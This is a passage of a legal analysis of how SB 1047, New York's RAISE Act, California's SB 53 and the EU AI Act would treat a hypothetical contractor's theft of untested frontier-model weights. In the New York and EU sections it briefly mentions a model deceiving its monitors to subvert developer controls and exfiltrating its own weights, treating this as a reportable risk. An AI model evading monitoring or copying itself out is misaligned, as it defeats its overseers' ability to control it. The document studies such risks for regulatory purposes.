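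These limits apply only to the civil penalty. If someone used the leaked model to cause harm, the Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, with no stated cap. The developer could not use its terms of service to pass its liability to customers, because the bill voids such terms. That rule would cover an early-access customer like the one that leaked Mistral's model. It might not cover the contractor, who was not buying access to a product.

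The Attorney General could act before a leak, because the final text lets the office ask a court to order a developer to correct any violation. Brookings described the August amendments more narrowly, as allowing lawsuits only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The state might learn of weak security from the yearly outside audit or from an employee, whom the bill would protect from retaliation. But courts do not grant such orders easily, as thezvi noted. An order issued after a leak could make the developer improve its security but could not bring the weights back.

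### The dispute over stolen models in 2024

Public debate about the bill in 2024 focused much more on models that developers publish than on stolen ones. The critics' main complaint, that developers would be held responsible for copies they could not control, also applies to stolen models.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked lawmakers to limit developers' duties to cases in which they have control, arguing that they would otherwise be "liable for all kinds of downstream uses". In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, published by the trade group Chamber of Progress, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". A developer that lost its weights could make a stronger version of this complaint, because it never chose to let anyone retrain the model.

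Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter from the venture capital firm to Wiener, criticized the duties that apply before release. The firm listed the cybersecurity rule among obligations that would be expensive for startups, and objected that the bill covered developers "even if they never commercialize or sell" a model. It argued that American technology law usually starts to apply when a product reaches consumers. A law that applied only from launch would impose no duty to prevent a leak like the one in the invented case.

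Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the duty to be able to shut a model down ended once the model left the developer's possession. He repeated this in August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California. According to Brookings, the June wording left some doubt because it limited the duty for copies but not for "a covered model". The final amendments applied the same limit to the model itself.

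That answered the critics on shutdown but not on liability, which Calvin addressed separately. He said the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped. If a criminal altered a safe model to make it dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, the developer would not be responsible. This reassures developers of weak models more than developers of frontier models, which are the kind the bill covers.

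Wiener also argued that the bill created less liability than already existed, because anyone a model injures can sue under ordinary tort law, while only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz countered that contracts between developers and users limit many claims under existing law. That argument is weaker for stolen weights, because the thief's victims have no contract with the developer.

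Other critics thought the bill asked too little. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called its rules reasonable but argued that developers should also be strictly liable, at least for harm that comes from the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable abilities. If that liability covered harm done with stolen weights, even a developer with excellent security would have to pay for the harm, while under SB 1047 it would owe no penalty.

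## New York's RAISE Act: what changed between the 2025 and 2026 texts

New York's legislature passed the first text of the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, in June 2025, borrowing many terms from SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

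The 2025 text required a developer to protect its model reasonably well, but only once it was about to deploy the model. The 2026 text requires large developers to protect unreleased weights at all times, but lets them decide how.

### The 2025 text: no security duty until deployment

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that met SB 1047's thresholds. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, including the hypothetical developer.

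Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to write and implement a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors". It also had to detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk.

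All these duties in New York's first text applied only once the developer was ready to deploy, whereas SB 1047 would have required security before training began. Under the New York text, a developer could finish training and leave the weights on a badly protected server for months without breaking any rule.

The gap would often have been shorter, because "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model. The exceptions were training or developing that model, evaluating it or another frontier model, and complying with the law. A company whose engineers used an untested model to write code for its products would therefore already have deployed it. A company that used the model to help build its successor would probably have deployed it too, since the exception for development covered only "the frontier model".

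A developer that had already deployed a frontier model might also have had to protect its next one. The protocol for the older model had to describe protections for "frontier models within the large developer's control", and a new model on the company's servers is within its control. The developer could argue that each protocol covered only the model about to be deployed.

In the invented case, the security duty depends on how the developer had used its models, not on the theft. If it had put the model to work internally, it needed a protocol in place before the contractor copied anything. If it had only trained and evaluated the model, and had no earlier frontier model in service, it had no duty under this text to protect the weights.

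### Whether the theft was a deployment under the 2025 text

The definition of "deploy" also covered making a model "foreseeably available to one or more third parties for use, modification, copying", or combination with other software. The Attorney General could argue that a developer with weak security makes its weights foreseeably available for copying, and the contractor did copy them. This argument is somewhat stronger than the one available under SB 1047, because New York's text applied "foreseeably" to a model's availability, while SB 1047 applied it to the public's use of the model.

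The objections to that reading of SB 1047 apply here too, because the text again describes an act by the developer and lists theft separately as an incident to report. A court would probably have sided with the developer if the weights were stolen, but perhaps not if the developer uploaded them by mistake.

However a court ruled, the developer might have had to report the theft to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours. Nobody had to be hurt first, but the theft had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This requirement gave the developer of an untested model the same excuse as SB 1047's similar wording.

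### Harm done by somebody else

Under the 2025 text, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would count as resulting from the developer's activities only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

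Suppose a stranger downloads the hypothetical developer's weights and uses them to make a weapon. If the stranger could not have made it without the model, the developer's storage of the model was arguably a substantial factor. A rule that stopped contractors from copying weights on their own would have been a reasonable security measure. The second part of the test is difficult because, although criminal use of a leaked frontier model is plainly possible, the state would have to show that it was a *probable* consequence of poor storage.

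The developer would also have a weak argument if it claimed that it could not foresee what an untested model would help people do, because "reasonably foreseeable" refers to what a sensible developer would have expected, and a sensible developer might have tested the model sooner.

This test determined which harms a developer had to guard against. It did not let victims sue under the Act, because the text ruled out a private right of action. The 2026 text replaced the test with a reference to a risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Because the new text still covers storage, a risk from theft can still be a catastrophic risk.

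### Eight days in March 2026

The 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the second chamber of the legislature passed the replacement on 11 March, but Hochul didn't sign it until 27 March. The section that moved the start date to 1 January 2027 took effect as soon as she signed.

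On a plain reading, the 2025 text was therefore in force for eight days. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also gives 19 March as the day the Act entered into force, though "with a grace period". The entry is weak support because it describes the duties in the replacement text, which the governor had not yet signed on that date. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this, and there is no known case of the state enforcing the law during those eight days.

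New York has had no frontier-model duties in force since 27 March. Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October 2026, contains only the new wording, with a note that it takes effect in January.

### The 2026 text: developers write their own security rules

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the first text entirely. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The hypothetical developer meets both conditions.

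A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording includes a contractor with access to the servers, whether a court considers the contractor internal or external.

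The framework applies to all of the developer's frontier models, including those it has not deployed. The 2026 text is stricter than the 2025 text in this respect, because a developer can no longer leave a finished model unprotected until launch. The framework might still not cover a model stolen early in training, since the 2026 text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

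The 2026 text sets a weaker security standard. The 2025 text required a developer's protocol to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity. The 2026 text only requires a framework that describes the developer's practices, so a company could comply by describing modest practices and following them, even if its weights leaked. The legislature's findings mention "reasonable precaution" and "due care", but findings explain a law's purpose and do not impose duties.

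The state would have some arguments against a very thin framework, because the law requires detail and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant" document. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A company that ignored a well-known security standard would have to address it in the framework, and a false account of its own compliance would be a separate violation. Even so, a court would be judging the quality of a document, and only indirectly the security of a server.

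The testing rules are also indirect and don't require a developer to test each model by a given date. The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". By the time it deploys, the developer must publish a report summarizing those assessments. In the hypothetical case, the developer would be late if its framework promised to test every model at the end of training, but not if it promised only to test before launch.

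The new definition of "deploy" makes it harder to treat the leak as a release. It covers making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and no longer includes the word "foreseeably" or the developer's own use. The Attorney General could point out that the contractor was a third party and that the developer let him onto its servers. But access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model doesn't count, and permission to maintain a server is hardly permission to use or copy the model on it. The contractor's theft is therefore very unlikely to count as deployment by the developer, or to have made the report on its assessments due.

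The remaining question is whether the developer followed its framework. If the developer promised that two employees would approve every copy of the weights, and the contractor copied them alone, the violation is easy to prove. If it promised only "strong access controls", the state would have to show that the controls were missing or that nobody applied them. The theft alone would not prove that, because a skilled thief can defeat controls that a company does apply.

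### Whether a model on sale has "unreleased" weights

The 2026 text does not define "unreleased". This doesn't affect the invented case, because the developer had neither launched the model nor published its weights. But if the developer had finished its tests, launched the model as an online service in April and lost the weights in May, it might be unclear whether the model was "unreleased". Customers would have been using it for a month, although the weights had never left the company's servers before the leak.

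On a narrow reading, a model is released once customers can use it, and the framework would no longer have to cover the security of its weights after that. The report due at deployment must state "the release date of the frontier model", which suggests that selling access is a kind of release. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) similarly describes the duty as protecting the weights of models that companies have not yet launched.

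On a broader reading, the weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes them. The wording favours this, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model. The drafters also defined "deploy", and could have written "undeployed" if they had meant models not yet on sale. The New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, from the bill's sponsor, describes the duty as cybersecurity "to prevent model theft", with no exception for models on sale.

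The broader reading also fits the law's purpose better. A thief would get the same files in May as in March, and it would be odd for the duty to end when the model goes into everyday use. Still, courts are often reluctant to penalize a company under an unclear rule, and a developer could fairly argue that its launch counts as a release under the text. The state office that runs the Act can settle the point by regulation but apparently has not. A developer can also settle it for itself by promising in its framework to protect all its weights, because the law would then require it to keep that promise.

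### Reporting a theft only after someone is hurt

Under the 2025 text, a developer could have to report a theft of weights because of the danger it created. Under the 2026 text, a developer must report unauthorized access to, or modification or exfiltration of, weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the report is due to the state within 72 hours. The hypothetical developer therefore owes no incident report, even though strangers are downloading an untested frontier model.

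The 24-hour rule for emergencies, which resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, doesn't fill the gap. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft isn't one until someone has died or been injured. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a theft that is about to kill someone but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

When someone is eventually hurt, the developer may not know. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, and the developer has little reason to look for injuries it would have to report.

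A separate clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That clause requires no injury. If the invented model had deceived its monitors and copied its own weights to the internet, the developer would probably have had to tell New York within 72 hours, but it would not have had to report a contractor who put the same files there.

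Minor access could reasonably be left out of the reports. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and an office notified of every such event might miss the serious ones. But copying the full weights of a frontier model isn't minor. The FRONTIER Act's rule on exfiltration doesn't depend on injury.

Hochul's complaint about specificity doesn't explain the change either. More likely, New York adopted California's definition along with the rest of California's wording.

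### Penalties, and the developers that escape them

The 2025 text set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for any later one. The 2026 text cut both limits by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. Under the 2025 text, the Attorney General could seek these penalties and also ask a court to order a developer to comply. The 2026 text does not mention court orders. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the new fines as "starting at" $1 million, but the statute sets that figure as the maximum for a first violation.

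If the invented developer broke its own framework, a first penalty could cost it at most 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. If the framework had promised both good security and testing, a court might treat failures in each as separate violations, which would raise the maximum to $4 million. As in the first text, the people harmed cannot sue under the Act, although it does not affect their rights under other laws. The developer may also argue that someone else, such as the contractor, was responsible for any harm.

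Smaller companies have far fewer duties under the 2026 text. A developer that spent the same $200 million on training but had revenue of $300 million would have been covered by the 2025 text because of its spending. Under the 2026 text it is a "frontier developer" but not a large one, so it needs no framework and has no duty under the Act to secure its weights. It must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report when it deploys a model, but the penalty clause names only large developers. The Act therefore provides no penalty if the developer fails to report a death caused by its leaked model.

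The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a company that grows past $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. A company with rich investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and stay below the threshold indefinitely.

### The same theft under California's SB 53

New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, define catastrophic risk identically and require the same frameworks and transparency reports.

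The hypothetical developer would therefore face the same central question in California: whether it followed its own framework. Wiley notes that New York took the framework clause from the California act, so the uncertainty about "unreleased" weights exists in both states. A ruling in one state would probably influence the other.

California's reporting rule, like New York's, applies only once the theft has hurt someone. It gives the developer 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services, while New York's rule allows 72 hours. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it does not rise for later violations.

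SB 53 protects employees who report problems, and Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act does not. This protection matters for leaks because a company's engineers can tell whether it enforces its limits on copying weights, while few outsiders can.

The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no express limit of this kind. If the hypothetical developer trained its model in Texas with staff in California, and had not yet launched it, the model had no obvious connection with New York when the contractor took it. The Attorney General could argue that the model began "operating" in New York as soon as someone there ran a leaked copy. That might bring the model under the Act from then on, but it would be hard to penalize the developer for earlier security failures.

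A developer that did part of the work in New York would have no such defence.

### Enforcement and the next changes

New York has been preparing to enforce the new text. The Act assigns its administration to DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of financial firms for almost a decade. DIGIT had its first full-time employee by September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. On 10 November it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

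DIGIT may adopt regulations to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could try to require notice of every confirmed theft of frontier weights. Developers would object that the legislature chose to require reports only of thefts that cause death or injury, and a court might agree.

Until then, the office might learn of a theft from a developer's quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so a summary covering February might not arrive until the end of April. A developer could also leave the theft out, on the ground that a theft isn't internal use.

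At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a more ambitious rewrite known as RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including a rich company with no product. Examiners licensed by the state would check developers' safety practices, so the state could find out before a leak that a developer was not following its safety framework.

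Developers would also have to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. A leak of its weights might count, depending on how the bill defines such an increase.

Under the bill, fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. For a leak, the total would depend on when the violation ended. The daily fines in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill have the same difficulty.

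Federal law could override the RAISE Act. Hochul signed the first text eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws likely targets. An executive order does not cancel a state law, so the department would have to win in court.

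Congress could override the states directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them regulate models after deployment. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the ban would last three years.

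The draft would prevent New York from regulating how developers guard against theft before launch, because a rule on securing an undeployed model looks like a rule on development. It would still allow state laws of "general applicability", which probably include ordinary negligence law.

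## The European Union: placing on the market, and the security chapter of the code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, most of a developer's duties begin when it places a model "on the market", and a theft doesn't fit that phrase well. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to keep them secure, and describes that duty as lasting for the model's whole lifecycle, which begins long before launch. In the invented case, the hard question is whether the security duty already binds a developer that has not launched the model.

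The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the invented model qualifies. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it.

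### Whether a theft places a model on the market

The Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means the "supply" of a model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will interpret these rules when enforcing them. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an online service, copying it onto a customer's machines, and uploading it to a public site for download.

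In the hypothetical case, the developer did not supply the weights to anyone. The contractor supplied them to strangers, but giving away stolen files is not usually a business activity. Even if he had sold them, he would not be the model's "provider", the Act's term for the company that owes the duties, because he neither developed the model nor had it developed for him.

The uploading example doesn't specify who uploads the model, so read alone it could cover the contractor. But where the guidelines discuss who the provider is in such a case, they describe a developer that uploads its own model. They also tell readers to interpret the examples in line with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The Blue Guide ties making a product available to an offer or agreement to transfer it, and a theft involves neither.

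An employee's mistaken upload is harder to defend, because the developer's own staff would have put the files on a public site. The developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody paid, but it could still argue that it never offered the model to anyone.

Copying a model onto a customer's own machines already places it on the market, so a later leak by that customer would not affect the release trigger. A developer in the position of Mistral, whose early-access customer leaked the Miqu model, would have had to complete the full assessment before handing over the copy.

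A developer can also place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. If the hypothetical developer had used its untested model to run a service for customers, the tests were already overdue when the contractor copied the weights. It is less clear whether using the model to help engineers write code counts, because a company could probably provide its product without it. New York's 2025 text was stricter because it counted such use as deployment.

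Outsiders who modify the leaked model will rarely take on duties of their own. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the person can't know or estimate that figure, as may happen with a leaked model, the threshold for a model of this class is a third of 10^25 operations. Making a model stop refusing requests takes far less computing power than either threshold.

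### Whether the developer is a "provider" before launch

A provider is a person or organization that develops a model, or has one developed, "and places it on the market" under its own name or trademark. The Commission applies the market condition to companies that build their own models. Under its guidelines, a company is the provider if it develops a model and places it on the market. Grammatically, the condition could apply only to companies that have someone else develop the model, in which case a company that builds its own would be a provider from the start.

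If the leaked model is the only one the developer has ever made, the developer could argue that it isn't yet a provider and that Article 55 doesn't bind it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this argument because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A finished model awaiting tests arguably falls within that exclusion.

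One of the Act's recitals supports the same conclusion. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers' obligations "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties by themselves.

The Commission can answer that some duties start before launch. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate their computing needs before the main training run, so a notice can be due before training begins. That deadline would make little sense if nobody could be a provider before launch.

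Recital 115 adds that developers should protect a model "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". Under the guidelines, the lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run, and the model remains the same model from then on, through development, sale and use. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued in October 2026 that the Act can keep up with new risks partly because its rules cover the lifecycle of models.

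A court could reconcile these provisions by holding that the duties bind any developer that trains a model to sell it in the EU. The guidelines use a similar test for companies that were training a model in August 2025 "with a view to placing it on the market". On this reading, the hypothetical developer already had to protect its weights when the contractor took them, because it was planning a launch.

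But a developer with nothing on sale in the EU would have a serious chance of winning, because its argument relies on the Act's own definitions, while the reading relies on recitals and on guidelines that do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point, and no case has yet required it to.

If the developer won, it would have a reason to cancel the launch after a leak, because it would not become the provider of a model it never sold. If it launched the model anyway, the Commission could argue that it was now the provider of a model whose lifecycle included the theft.

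The argument is much less useful to a company that already sells a powerful model in the EU, as one with $1 billion in revenue may well do. Such a company must protect the model on sale and the infrastructure that holds it. If both models were on servers the contractor could reach, the theft would be evidence that the older model was exposed too. The Commission could then fine the developer over the older model without deciding whether the Act covered the new one. If the older model went on sale before 2 August 2025, the Commission might have to wait, because the Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make such models comply.

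### The duty to protect the weights

On cybersecurity, Article 55 requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Under Recital 115, developers should take account of accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and theft. The drafters treated an unauthorised release as something security should prevent, and used "placing on the market" for what the developer does on purpose. A leak can therefore be a release under the security duty without triggering the duties that come with a launch.

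Under Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers that sign the chapter must protect their models throughout their lifecycle, so that the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft remain acceptable.

Each signatory must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should withstand. It must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with strong hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

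The code doesn't list government hackers as a required category, unlike SB 1047, which in effect did so with its "advanced persistent threats". A signatory must cover them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors", given what its models can do or will soon be able to do. The developer of a frontier model would struggle to argue that it expected no government to be interested in its weights.

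Insiders matter more in the hypothetical case. The code's definition of insider threats covers hostile acts by people with access to a company's sensitive resources, a model copying itself out of the company's systems, and accidental leaks. It therefore includes a contractor who abuses his access to the servers.

An appendix turns the goal into measures. For unreleased weights, a signatory must:

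- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- control access to those devices, with alerts if anyone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use;
- keep everyone except necessary staff out of the data centres.

The code also requires the signatory to individually authorize each person and program with access to the weights, review the list at least every six months, and make the software interfaces they use harder to abuse, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Because a frontier model's files are very large, a speed limit can lengthen a theft from minutes to days. To guard against insiders, the signatory must run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and periodically test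 the integrity of its staff.

The alert for copying targets almost exactly what the contractor did. If the developer had no such alert, it would have to show that it met the same objective another way, which the code permits. If it had one and nobody responded, the Commission could cite another measure, which calls for a security team to monitor for suspicious activity and respond in good time. The theft alone would not prove that the security was inadequate, a point EU judges have accepted for hacked personal data.

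The code also lets a signatory phase in its measures as a model becomes more capable. But the security goal must reflect the capabilities that the developer expects, and a company that spends $200 million on computing expects a capable model. The developer of an untested model would therefore have a weak excuse if it claimed that it didn't yet know the model needed full protection.

New York's law lets a large developer choose its security practices and then requires it to follow them. The code requires signatories to pursue every objective, though they can choose how, so a minimal security plan is much harder to defend.

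### Tests before launch and during development

The code requires developers to complete the full assessment of a model before placing it on the market. The assessment includes evaluations by outside experts, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators must also have access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, which resemble what a thief could make from leaked weights.

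The code also requires signatories to run lighter evaluations before then, during development. Each signatory sets its own trigger points for these evaluations, based for example on elapsed time, computing power used or the stage of development. It must describe the trigger points in a safety framework, which it must complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. It then has five business days to give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The regulator could therefore have a record of the promised tests before training ends.

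In the hypothetical case, if the developer had committed in its framework to a check at the end of training and skipped it, it had broken that commitment before the contractor copied anything. If only the full assessment remained, the developer was still on schedule, as it would be under SB 1047.

Another commitment could apply even without a missed test. A signatory may proceed with developing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and the code lists vulnerability to leakage and theft among the sources of risk. A developer that had honestly assessed the risk of giving an unsupervised contractor access to the weights might have concluded that it should fix its security before finishing the training run. But the lighter evaluations test the model, so they might not reveal a weakness in the company's access controls.

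Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A company that followed this advice would still have the weights on its servers, so the security duty has to apply whether or not the company launches the system.

### When the security duty stops

Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights are "publicly available for download". This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But a model can be worse at most tasks and better at a dangerous one, such as designing a pathogen, and the code doesn't specify how to compare such models. A developer that hasn't tested its model would have trouble showing that it qualifies for the exemption.

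A leak could also widen the exemption for other signatories. The condition depends on whether people can download the stronger model, not on whether its owner intended that. If the invented model's files on a file-sharing network count, one company's leak would free every other signatory from Commitment 6 for any model weaker than the leaked one. The drafters were probably thinking of models that companies publish deliberately, but the wording isn't limited to those.

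The duty to protect a particular model ends when its weights "are made publicly available for download" or when the developer securely deletes them. This clause doesn't specify who must make them available either, so the contractor's upload might end the developer's duty. Ending the duty would do limited harm for the files already in circulation, because protecting the original no longer keeps them from anyone, but it would not excuse the poor security that led to the leak.

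The greater danger concerns other versions of the same model that have not leaked, such as one the developer has trained further. Under the glossary, "model" can mean a particular version where the context requires it, and readers are meant to interpret the code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. A regulator would therefore probably insist that the developer keep protecting those versions.

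The same clause settles whether weights stay "unreleased" once a model is on sale, which New York's law leaves open. The code's appendix also uses the word "unreleased", but customers of an online service can't download the weights, so under Commitment 6 the developer must keep protecting them after launch.

### Five days to report a theft

The code requires a signatory to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. Such breaches expressly include the exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself. A signatory must also report a breach that it suspects with reasonable likelihood. These duties apply even if nobody is hurt, so in the invented case the developer would have to report to the EU, although New York and California would not yet require a report.

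The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor. Access alone is enough, so a signatory might have to report an intruder who reached the weights but did not take them. The contractor had permission to be on the servers but not to take the weights, and the developer would be unwise to argue that this limited permission made him an authorised actor.

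An employee's upload of the wrong folder fits the definition less clearly, because the employee may have been authorized to handle the files. The upload could still be a serious breach, since the code gives exfiltration as only one example of such a breach.

The initial report must cover when the breach happened, what harm followed, the events that led to it, and what the developer has done in response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, which have to repair the harm only "if possible", so a leak of weights can count as resolved even if the harm cannot be repaired.

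Under the code, a signatory's incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives a developer some reason to report early, but the Commission could still use the report's account of what led to the theft to look for a breach of Article 55.

A developer that hasn't signed the code has more room to argue that it need not report a theft of weights. Article 55 requires it to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines these only for AI systems, and the definition lists results such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the reporting duty as also covering the theft of weights, because a theft bears on the developer's duties to reduce risks and keep the model secure. A developer outside the code could reply that a theft with no victims falls outside the Act's definition, and the Court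 of Justice might agree.

### Who has to follow the code

Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and others. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has met its duties under the Act. If a signatory breaks a commitment, the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act itself, in this case most likely of Article 55.

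If a developer signs the code, the Commission has committed to focus its checks on whether the developer follows it, and may reduce a fine if it does. Developers that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. A developer that refuses the security chapter will therefore probably still have to explain why its protection is as good as the chapter's.

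The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. Meta declined to sign, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer can also sign only part of the code. Elon Musk's xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

The chapter may have influence outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the norms that will shape what the world expects of frontier developers. New York's law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, so a court there could find it useful to compare a vague security framework with the chapter.

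### The Commission's first questions about security

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models itself, impose fines, and require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, though a recall would not reach leaked copies.

The Commission used these powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August 2026, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. The requests followed hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

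Some of the questions concerned weight leaks directly. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission asked developers for evidence of how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked about the physical protection of infrastructure, the access developers give outside evaluators, and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations.

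It is unclear how many developers had to answer the security questions. Virkkunen put the number at about 10, with about 20 other firms receiving questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives more than 30 for copyright alone and no figure for the rest. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

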